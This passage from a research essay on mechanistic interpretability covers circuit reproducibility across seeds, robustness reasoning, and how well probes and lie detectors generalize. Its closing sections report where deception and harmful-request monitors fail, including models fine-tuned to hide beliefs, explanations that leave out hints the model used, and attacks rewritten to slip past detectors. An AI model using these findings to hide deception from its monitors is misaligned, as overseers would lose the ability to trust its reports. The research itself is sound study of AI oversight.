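OpenAI's model is clearly different, but the seed may not be the reason. It was trained on different data and scales its attention scores differently from the other five models. Those five, which differ only in seed, all need two heads at the 90% threshold. Their head counts vary only at 95%, where small differences in the success rate determine whether a third head is needed.

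A model can also cross such a threshold during training. In the second half of the seed-21 model's training, the circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back to two, while the success rate of the best pair varied only between 93.7% and 96.3%. Success rate is therefore a better measure than circuit size for comparing models.

In each of the five models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and it is a different pair in each model. The approximate depth is reproducible, though, since every one of these pairs has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. Head 8.7 appears in two of the pairs, but if each model's layer 8 head were picked at random from the 12 in that layer, there would be a 62% chance that at least two models shared one.

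Circuit size did not grow steadily with model size in three Qwen models that recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each needed exactly three heads, and the one with 1.5 billion needed two. This doesn't contradict the growth that Tigges and colleagues found, because they counted components at every position in the prompt, while these counts cover only heads at the last token.

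### Features that depend on the seed

Some researchers build circuits from learned features instead of attention heads. To find these features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder has its own random seed, and changing it can produce different features from the same model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's features pointed in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

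The features that rarely recurred still occupied, as a group, a similar part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Two autoencoders can divide the same subspace into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

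In GPT-2, the rarely recurring features fill about 60% of the available dimensions by the paper's measure, and two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. The artificial data show that the explanation can be right, but not that it accounts for every feature that failed to recur.

Removing a set of rarely recurring features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a set of recurring ones a quarter the size. A circuit made mostly of recurring features is therefore safer to rely on, while one that depends on rarely recurring features may be better described in terms of the whole subspace.

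Unlike the others, these experiments kept the model the same and changed only the tool. If a feature disappears when the tool is rerun, that casts doubt on the original claim about the model. In a control test on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated descriptions of the features could still score well, but rerunning the tool exposed a problem because few of the features recurred.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

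Researchers normally have to work out two models' algorithms before they can decide whether they are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, from March 2026, describes a way to compare the models without doing this. The researchers make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. The two models' "congruity" is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the activations don't distinguish the two models.

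The researchers calibrated the method on 600 transformers they had built from six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Each transformer checked whether a list contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

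For indirect objects, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. This fits the evidence that Pythia's circuit is similar across sizes but differs from GPT-2's. However, models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations alike even if their algorithms differed. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and the researchers could only guess why. The method requires knowing which parts of each model belong to the circuit, so that it can leave them unchanged. Researchers therefore still have to find the second model's circuit, though they don't have to interpret it.

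### Scope without depth

Swapping heads 8.4 and 10.10 redirects the answer 96% of the time in the seed-21 model, but those two heads aren't enough to redirect it in the other four. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, this limits the claim's scope to one model but doesn't affect its depth, because the result in that model doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Likewise, their imaginary circuit N2 occurs in only one species of snail, which limits the scope of explanations that use it but not their depth.

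Once training is over, the seed affects the model only through the weights. If the weights stay the same, changing the seed cannot change the result of an intervention. The seed is therefore not a background condition for the trained model, and an account that fails with another seed is not, for that reason, sensitive to its background.

The same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Woodward allows a generalization to be invariant even if it holds only for a limited time. Head 4.6 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia was a Name Mover for about 26 billion tokens of training. An account of what it did during that period could be as deep as an account of a head that kept its function until the end of training.

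A harder objection is that an explanation's failure in another model can reveal a missing variable, just as the failure of Galileo's law on Mars reveals that it leaves out the planet's mass. That omission is part of why the law is shallower than Newton's laws. But a failure in another model reveals such an omission only if the missing factor could also vary in the original model. Galileo's law is shallow because changing the Earth's mass would make it false on Earth. Similarly, suppose one model has a weaker signal than another and so needs three heads instead of two. Researchers could weaken the signal in the two-head model and see whether it then needs a third head. If it does, the original explanation of that model left out signal strength, and adding it would make the explanation deeper. If no change to the two-head model has that effect, the comparison shows only that the two models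 differ.

Bali and colleagues warn that circuits nobody has checked in other copies of a model "risk being stochastic artifacts", which could mean two things. The researchers could be wrong about their own model, or the circuit could be real but a product of chance, so that another seed would have led to something else. The pairs of heads in the five GPT-2 models are artifacts only in the second sense, since each pair works in its own model.

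### When an account has to survive retraining

When the question is why training produced a mechanism, the system under study is the training process, and the seed, data, model size and weight decay are variables in it. Changing one of them is an intervention on that system, not a move to another system. An account that predicts that Name Movers will form within the first 8 billion tokens is shallow if it holds for only one seed, because it can't be used to predict what the same process would have produced from another seed. Bali and colleagues change one such variable when they compare training with and without weight decay and keep the rest of the recipe the same.

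Some people want to reuse an account of a mechanism after the model changes, or for a different model. A company that monitors a particular attention head, for example, will need to know whether the monitor still works after the next round of training. Trott argues that interpretability research mostly aims at general findings, not descriptions of single models, and quotes Chris Olah and others on the "universality hypothesis", which holds that different models learn the same features and circuits. They argue that if the hypothesis is true, researchers could build a catalogue of these features and circuits, like a periodic table, but if it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stop changing.

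Automated tools weaken this argument, because researchers could use them to find the circuit again in each new model. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of what makes two models alike. A more practical reply is that, after finding a circuit, researchers can need many more interventions to test how far the account holds. If nothing carries over from one model to the next, they have to repeat all of that work.

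For these purposes, reproducibility is essential, and even five seeds are weak evidence of it. If a pattern appears in all five, the chance that it fails in another model could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of most of their models, and if a pattern appeared in all 50, that upper limit would be about 6%.

### Finding the level that recurs

When a circuit fails to reproduce, Hu and colleagues recommend using the failure to reconsider the level of description. If the heads change but the algorithm doesn't, the heads may be details of one implementation, and the explanation should move up a level. They cite two examples, Tigges and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues, the second of which involves features that vary and subspaces that recur. They add that the search for the right level might also confirm the original one, or show that different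 levels capture different parts of the mechanism.

This is good advice up to a point, but a vague enough description will fit almost any two models, and nobody can use it to predict the result of an intervention. Researchers should look for the most detailed description that recurs, and consider what detail they lose by adopting it. For example, the three-step algorithm covers more models than a list of heads does, but it doesn't identify which heads to edit.

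Researchers can also describe the mechanism at both levels. In the five GPT-2 models, the general pattern is one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, while the exact pair is specific to each model. If the pattern holds for a sixth seed, a researcher would need to search only 288 pairs instead of 10,296. They would still need to test the pair they found, because the pattern alone doesn't show that it works in that model.

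## Checking a result with several methods

If every test of a claim about a circuit uses activation patching, a flaw in patching could make the claim pass all of them even if it is false. Researchers can guard against this by triangulation, which means supporting one conclusion with several methods that are unlikely to share errors. Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists can reach it by several means, but they disagree about when robustness makes a result more likely to be true.

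### A well-supported claim can be shallow

Triangulation is evidence that a claim is true, but it doesn't widen the claim's range of invariance, which is part of the claim itself. Suppose physicists measure Galileo's constant by dropping stones, timing pendulums and rolling balls down slopes, and get about 4.9 every time. They can be very confident in the constant, but they still can't use Galileo's law to work out how long a stone takes to fall on Mars. Likewise, if patching, a probe and an analysis of the weights all supported the claim that head 9.9 affects the answer to the sentence about Mary, John and the store, the claim would be more certain but no deeper.

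"Robustness" can refer to either idea. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, list four kinds that Woodward distinguished in 2006:

| Kind | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | a measured value | the measuring method |
| Inferential | a conclusion drawn from data | the assumptions used to analyse the data |
| Derivational | a result derived from theoretical models | the modelling assumptions |
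| Causal | a causal relationship | the surrounding conditions |

Only causal robustness resembles invariance or stability. Woodward warned that the reasons for valuing one kind may not apply to another.

The same experiments can sometimes both confirm a result and show how widely an explanation holds. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference whether researchers replace its output with zeros, an average or values from another prompt, they have more evidence that the head matters. If their account also predicted the size of each drop, they have shown that the account holds over a wider range of interventions.

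### The argument from agreement

Population biologists use mathematical models with false simplifying assumptions, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommends using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. His much-quoted phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" means that if all the models give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

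For example, Levins derived the result that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions from three models. One had a few distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third included genes. By contrast, two models implied that populations with a higher growth rate $r$ are smaller on average, but only because both assumed that a high $r$ also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds the number $K$ that the environment can support. Adding deaths from predators at a rate $p$ can reverse the result:

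$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K} - px$$

The population $x$ now settles at $K(1-p/r)$, which rises with $r$. If $p$ is 0.1, increasing $r$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from $0.5K$ to $0.8K$. The two original models agreed because they shared an assumption that may be false.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves little. Levins (1993) summarizes their argument in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if all are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement doesn't establish the result. Orzack and Sober also worried that biologists were treating agreement between models as a substitute for observation.

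Levins replied that most models are partly true. Let $C$ be the part that the models share and $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ the simplifications that differ. If $C$ implies a result $R$ when combined with each $V_i$, and the $V_i$ cover every admissible alternative, then $C$ alone implies $R$. Showing that $C$ is true still requires observation. If the $V_i$ cover only some of the alternatives, agreement among the models gives some confidence in $R$ but does not prove it.

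This is a good reply, but it shows how much depends on the choice of alternatives. In circuit research, $C$ could be the network and its prompts, and each $V_i$ a way of replacing activations. If a head seems important under zero, mean and resampling ablation, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three the researchers chose. It could still depend on something all ablations have in common, such as the fact that they can cause backup heads to compensate.

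### How much a second method adds

When a claim passes a method's test, the odds that it is true are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the method passes true claims divided by the rate at which it passes false ones. Stegenga and Menon explain that the likelihood ratios of two results multiply if the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

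Suppose each of two methods always passes a right claim but also passes a wrong one 20% of the time. Each has a likelihood ratio of $1/0.2 = 5$. If both methods pass a claim that started with a 50% chance of being true, the result depends on how often they make the same errors:

| Errors | Chance that both pass a wrong claim | Odds multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 25 | 96% |
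| Shared half the time | 12% | 8.3 | 89% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 5 | 83% |

In the middle row, the methods make identical errors half the time and independent errors the other half, so the chance that both pass a wrong claim is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.12$.

Adding more methods with the same weakness soon stops helping. If all the methods make identical errors half the time, the chance that they all pass a wrong claim never falls below 10%, so their agreement never raises the odds that the claim is right more than tenfold. A single method that passed only 5% of wrong claims would raise those odds twentyfold. Improving the controls on one method can therefore help more than adding several others.

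Biologists learned this from the mesosome, a structure they thought they had discovered inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Stegenga and Menon recount that researchers saw mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, in samples prepared in several ways, and reported them in living cells. Others purified mesosomes from several species and tried to work out their function. Most scientists eventually concluded that the structures were artifacts, partly because new ways of preparing the bacteria gave different results.

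#### What counts as independent

Stegenga and Menon argue that two results can support a claim less together than either does alone, even when the methods behind them use different materials or theories. They conclude that such differences don't make methods independent enough, contrary to what many philosophers assume. Suppose the claim is that exactly one of two heads copies the name, and the most likely alternative is that neither does. Evidence that the first head copies the name supports the claim, as does evidence that the second head does, but the two together refute it.

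They also point out that methods can safely share well-established assumptions. For example, most interpretability methods assume that the software records activations correctly, which is little cause for concern. It is riskier for two methods to share the assumption that the network stores a variable as a single direction.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that the methods used to check a result need not be independent, but each should rule out another explanation for it. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that their unusual shape was responsible, but other kinds of pollen moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, which showed that the motion had nothing to do with life. These experiments were nearly identical, and a flaw in one would probably have affected the others. But each ruled out another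 explanation, and they later helped to show that molecules in the water caused the motion.

On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support if we would expect its result under the favored explanation and a different result under a surviving rival. This fits circuit research well. If patching the S-Inhibition heads changes the answer, a rival explanation is that any foreign activation would have changed it. Patching in the same two signals from a different template, one of the tests already suggested for the two-signal equation, should leave the answer unchanged if the equation is right, so it helps rule out this rival. That experiment may be more useful than a probe, even though it shares nearly all its assumptions with the first one.

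Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it covers most agreement between models. Suppose several epidemic models predict that a treatment programme will end a disease. The truth of that prediction explains their agreement only if we also assume that the models are adequate for answering the question. The same problem arises when researchers replace part of a network with a simpler substitute and analyse that instead. Two analyses of the substitute may agree because of something that the substitute does but the original network doesn't.

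### Which interpretability methods can fail together

| Method | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | train a classifier to predict a variable from activations | The network may hold the information without using it. |
| Patching | copy activations from another run | The output may change for reasons unrelated to the variable. |
| Sparse features | rewrite activations as a sum of learned features | The features may reflect how the tool was trained. |
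| Attribution graph | estimate how much each learned feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt | The features may be wrong, or the estimates may miss non-linear effects. |
| Weight analysis | work out from the weights what a component could do | The component may not do it on the prompts in question. |

Probes and sparse features can easily fail together. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, classify both as correlational, so neither method is enough to show that the network uses the information the method finds. They add that studies using probes lack consistent baselines. An attribution graph built from sparse features inherits any errors in those features, so the graph is not separate evidence that a feature is real. Attribution graphs and gradient-based circuit discovery both rely on approximations that can fail when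 effects are strongly non-linear.

Patching and weight analysis have less in common than two patching methods do, because weight analysis mostly doesn't depend on how the network responds to altered activations. This makes the evidence for the Name Movers in GPT-2 small relatively strong. Wang and colleagues found these attention heads by path patching, then showed that the heads' weights would copy a name if the heads attended to it perfectly. The agreement between methods would be weaker evidence if they had chosen the heads with one patching method and confirmed them with a similar one.

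#### Networks with random weights

The 20% in the example above is invented, and researchers rarely know how often a method supports wrong claims. They can estimate this by applying the method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If it supports an account in nine out of ten such networks, its likelihood ratio is probably no more than about 1.1, so even a perfect score on the trained network is almost no evidence for the account.

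The flexible non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested did badly on this control, as did the automated descriptions of features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study. A method that passes the control may still be unreliable, because the real structure in a trained network can also produce misleading results.

#### Agreement for the wrong reason

Two methods may also agree because some heads matter for almost every task. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for a similar problem in 1959. Applied to circuits, it requires the two methods' circuits for the same task to overlap more than either method's circuits for different tasks do. Suppose patching and weight analysis find indirect-object circuits with an overlap of 0.4. If patching's own circuits for indirect objects and for end years overlap by 0.5, the agreement between methods may only reflect the heads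 both tasks need.

### Results that depend on the method

To measure a discovery method's accuracy, researchers need to know the correct circuit. They often compare the circuits it finds with ones planted in a network, or use faithfulness scores, as in MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and others. But two methods with high faithfulness scores have only passed the same test, and that test depends on which ablation is used.

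*FlyHack* avoids this problem by using a network small enough for exhaustive tests. Its model of the fly's visual system has 604 classes of connections, each linking one cell type to another. In ten trained copies of the model, *FlyHack* disabled each class in turn and measured how much the response to a moving pattern changed. It then compared these effects with estimates from attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method.

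| Estimates designed for | Compared with the effects of | Rank correlation | Chance of ranking an important connection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroing | zeroing | 0.89 | 93% |
| zeroing | replacing with an average | 0.13 | 93% |
| replacing with an average | replacing with an average | 0.87 | 97% |

The last column is the chance that a connection whose true effect is among the 20 largest gets a higher estimate than one outside that group. It is high in every row, so the estimates can be used to find most of the important connections, whichever intervention they were designed for. But when the interventions don't match, the estimates barely predict the ranking of all 604 connections. The second row's correlation is low because the estimates and the true effects are for different interventions, so a researcher who looked only at that correlation might wrongly conclude that attribution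 patching doesn't work.

The study also searched for small circuits that could reproduce the model's behaviour. When it replaced the other connections' signals with their averages over the same film clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Checking the wiring exposed an error that the behavioural score had not revealed. Only 3 of those 16 circuits had any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, and the averages themselves contained information about the clip. When the study used zeros instead, no circuit of up to 60 connections passed.

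The results also varied between trained copies and with how the study described a circuit. Silencing the main motion-detecting cells nearly eliminated the tested behaviour in 40 of the 50 copies, but 2 copies still met the criterion for reproducing it. A search for small sets of cell types that preserved the cells' preferred directions succeeded in 25 copies. The study then described the circuit as connections in six copies, and could discard 74% to 91% of the connections those cell types had added. Only two of the six passed when the sets of cell types also had to give responses of roughly the right size.

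These results come from a single architecture, and most of the detailed tests used the ten copies that ranked best on the task. The numbers may therefore be very different for language models. The need to match the estimate to the intervention applies more generally, because it follows from what the estimates mean.

### Three kinds of evidence with one weakness

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how several methods can favor a claim without establishing it. Eftekharizadeh asks whether language models that explain an answer reuse the computation that produced it. The models received multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)". In the three main models, the hint raised the rate of choosing the hinted option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations mentioned the hint at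 most 6.4% of the time. The models might still have used the hint internally without mentioning it.

Eftekharizadeh tried three common kinds of evidence and gave each its own control:

| Evidence | Favorable result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the hint's effect on the explanation. | They carry 2.4 times as much as similar random components. | Repeat the comparison on separate questions. | The ratio is 1.85, below the required 2.0. |
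| Patching in activations from the answering run changes the explanation's next-word probabilities. | The change is 0.194 on the study's scale. | Patch from a run with a different hint. | The change is 0.189. |
| A direction in the activations predicts which option the hint named, and erasing it changes those probabilities. | The largest effect is 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint. | Erase a direction fitted to scrambled labels. | The effect is 61% to 76% as large. |

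The third result, from Llama-3.2-3B, is the most instructive. The direction predicted the hint with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and erasing it had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But erasing a direction fitted to the wrong labels produced most of the same effect, so the effect came largely from the fitting procedure rather than the content of the hint. In the other two main models, erasing the direction had no clear effect.

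The three kinds of evidence use quite different techniques, but each can give a favorable result without depending on which option the hint named, so they can all be wrong in the same way. This illustrates Stegenga and Menon's point that different methods don't guarantee independent errors. If the three had been independent, with a likelihood ratio of 5 each, together they would have raised the odds 125-fold.

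The controls don't show that the explanations ignore the hint, because the models could use it through a route that the study didn't test. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the study's criterion on one test, in which the researcher replaced the value along the hint's direction with the value from a different hint. This had about 0.05% of the effect of changing the hint itself. The intervention also changed the activations about 3 times as much as one control did and 12 times as much as the other, which could explain its larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and didn't adjust the criterion afterwards, which makes the failures more credible.

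### When methods conflict

Stegenga argues that robustness is "worse than useless" when results conflict, because different kinds of evidence can't be combined coherently. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* disputes this, using lessons from clinical research. The problem should be easier for circuits than for medicine, because researchers can run every method on the same network and test each method on networks they already understand.

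When two methods disagree about a claim, how much the disagreement matters depends on how often each method misses right claims. Suppose two independent methods each pass 90% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a failure divides them by 8, so one of each lowers a probability of 50% to 36%. If the method that failed passes only half of all right claims, its failure is much weaker evidence, and the probability instead rises from 50% to 74%. A simple vote would be tied in both cases.

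Researchers should check that the methods test the same claim before weighing the results. A probe may find the position of the repeated name in a layer, while erasing that information doesn't change the answer. These results are compatible if the model doesn't use the information at that layer. In the fly network, the results of zero and average replacement also seemed to conflict until the study matched each estimate to its own intervention.

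If the conflict remains, researchers can rerun each method with new prompts and new random seeds to see whether the conflict is just noise. If one of the methods is biased, more data won't help, and they should test both methods on a network with a known circuit and on one with random weights. A method that misses the known circuit or finds one in the random network deserves less weight on the original question.

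Researchers can also look for an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. For example, if patching suggests that a head matters because of the position signal and weight analysis suggests that it copies the name directly, they can change the position signal while keeping the name fixed. Only the first account predicts that the answer will change.

When no available test settles the matter, researchers can report the weaker claim that both methods support, such as "the layer contains the position of the repeated name", and say which result counts against the stronger claim that the model uses this information in that layer.

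## Relying on a mechanism beyond the tested conditions

Even when several methods agree on a claim, they may all have tested it under the same conditions. Some safety arguments use evidence about a model's internals to predict how it will behave in untested situations. Developers have good reason to want such arguments, because users will send a model many more kinds of input than anyone can try in advance.

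### The argument and its main premise

Suppose a company finds a signal inside a model that rises when the model lies. Its safety argument might be:

1. In tests, the signal was high when the model lied and low when it was honest.
2. The relation between the signal and lying is the same in deployment as in the tests.
3. In deployment, the signal is low.
4. Therefore, the model is not lying in deployment.

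Experiments can support the first premise, and the company can check the third by reading the model's activations. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that the relation is invariant under every difference between testing and deployment, including differences nobody has thought of. If the signal is merely correlated with lying, it may fail as Woodward's barometer does when someone nails the dial in place.

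In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it only picks up something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". Only the strong hope needs the second premise to be reliably true.

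### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

The best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict a model's behavior under new conditions comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). They tried to predict which of a model's answers were right without checking them against the correct answers. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly worked out. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate.

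| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompts (accuracy before and after) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | give the name that occurs once | names of Chinese poets (98% to 83%); a reworded question (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag | judge whether a price is between two others | another currency symbol (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| RAVEL | name a city's country | another language (90% to 86%); different worked examples (90% to 78%) |
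| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions | options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B (65% to 60%); an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | follow an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | longer passages (97% to 96%); a reworded question (97% to 92%) |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model used the known mechanism on a new prompt. In the indirect-object task, one variable in the mechanism records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model answers "Mary" to a new prompt in which Mary is named first. The researcher copies the variable's value from that run into runs on other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. One such prompt is "Tom and Anna went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". The model normally answers "Anna", but with the copied value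 it should answer "Tom", the first name. The more often the copied value has the expected effect, the more likely it is that the model reached "Mary" by its usual mechanism and that "Mary" is right.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear classifier to identify the variable's value from the part of the activations that stores it. If the classifier gives "first" and "second" similar probabilities, the researcher predicts that the answer is wrong.

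Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own output, and with correctness probes, which are classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers without regard to what those activations do. They scored every method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

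On ordinary prompts, the baselines were competitive. A correctness probe on the prompt's last token scored 0.96 on PriceTag, against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency symbol changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. With Chinese names in the indirect-object task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, the best confidence measure 0.77 and the probe 0.61. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier baselines. Value probing was usually worse.

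This is a good result for causal analysis. Counterfactual simulation also matters for the safety argument because it intervenes on the model during a new prompt to check whether the mechanism still operates. A company could therefore partly test the second premise during deployment, although each check requires many extra runs of the model.

But the result depends on having identified a mechanism beforehand, and what researchers know about it limits what they can predict. For MMLU, they knew how the model selects an option but not how it does the algebra or recalls the law a question requires. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for the model's confidence. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large model comes to deceive someone.

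Huang and colleagues also chose changes that didn't alter the correct way to do the task. For example, a new currency symbol doesn't change how to compare prices, so a model that still uses its old mechanism should still answer correctly. In deployment, a model may encounter situations where the old mechanism is the wrong one to use. The method could also miss errors where the model computes a wrong value and then uses it in the normal way.

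UnlearnHP is the task most like a safety problem, and the results there were weaker. Counterfactual simulation scored at most 0.77 on reworded questions. On longer passages, a confidence measure scored 0.93 and outperformed it.

### Probes for harmful requests

Most proposals for monitoring models rely on probes rather than a known mechanism. Researchers can train a probe without knowing how the model works, so the case for the second premise rests mainly on how well probes have worked on new inputs.

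Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes in seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes' accuracy was nearly always above 98% on new examples from the training datasets, but often close to zero on harmful requests from other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but about 95% of the harmless requests in another new dataset, because it labeled almost everything unfamiliar as harmless.

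Further experiments showed that the probes had learned patterns in wording instead of harmfulness. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still classed 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded these requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

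These probes were easy to fool partly because each was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious effort at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained probes on several kinds of data and tested them on other kinds. The table gives the share of attacks that three of the team's probes missed.

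| Probe | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Conversations with several turns | Attacks rewritten to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages its score over the whole prompt | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| Learns which tokens to give more weight | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% |
| Takes the highest score from any ten-token stretch | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% |

The long prompts were mostly harmless code, so averaging diluted the few tokens that contained the attack. The third probe avoids this, and it handled long prompts even though its training data contained none. Google has used this work to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues limit their claims. They examined only inputs, focused on cyberattacks, and acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem for jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations. They could fix the problem with length because they knew about the change in advance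 and understood why it caused failures.

### Probes for deception

In *Rift* (2026), deception probes trained on lies about one subject separated lies from truths perfectly on other subjects. However, all the prompts used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

A change of scenario is harder for a probe to handle. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.61 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the first probe extracted it in a way that suited role-playing.

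Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from each new dataset to search for a small set of directions in the activations. With 8 to 15 of the right directions, a probe trained only on role-playing did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. To choose directions without such examples, they used a language model to predict which ones would generalize, based on descriptions of what they seemed to represent. This closed 78% of the gap on one insider trading dataset but only 25% on underperformance.

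Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that how well a truthfulness probe transfers depends on the kind of lie the model tells. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic or ethics, worked well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues also found a formula that predicts how well a probe will transfer, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. But the formula compares the probe with one trained on the new kind of data, so using it requires examples of that kind.

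Such failures may occur because the model lies in different ways, or because it uses the same mechanism but the probe also relies on details of its training examples. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) supports the second explanation. The same attention heads mattered for both sycophancy and lying, and transfer between the two reached an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model when the probe could use only the directions they share. If that explanation is right, a probe can fail even when the mechanism is stable, so a safety argument needs both to be stable.

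A probe can also do worse than chance. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. An existing probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe on a middle layer ranked the answers well, but it caught none of the lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. They also compared six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies from any of the four models. A detector they built from role-play about hiding knowledge flagged nearly every reply that contained "I do not know", whether or not the reply was true.

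For safety, the most relevant change in conditions is from lies that a prompt requests to lies instilled by training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as their belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they still held the belief they denied. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. The researchers conclude that no current method comes close to fulfilling the strong hope, but that the weak hope may still be realistic.

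More powerful detectors have the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data and 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Adding more varied lies to the training data didn't help. This makes Ying and colleagues' good result from training on every kind of data less reassuring, because their probe was tested only on kinds of lie it had been trained on.

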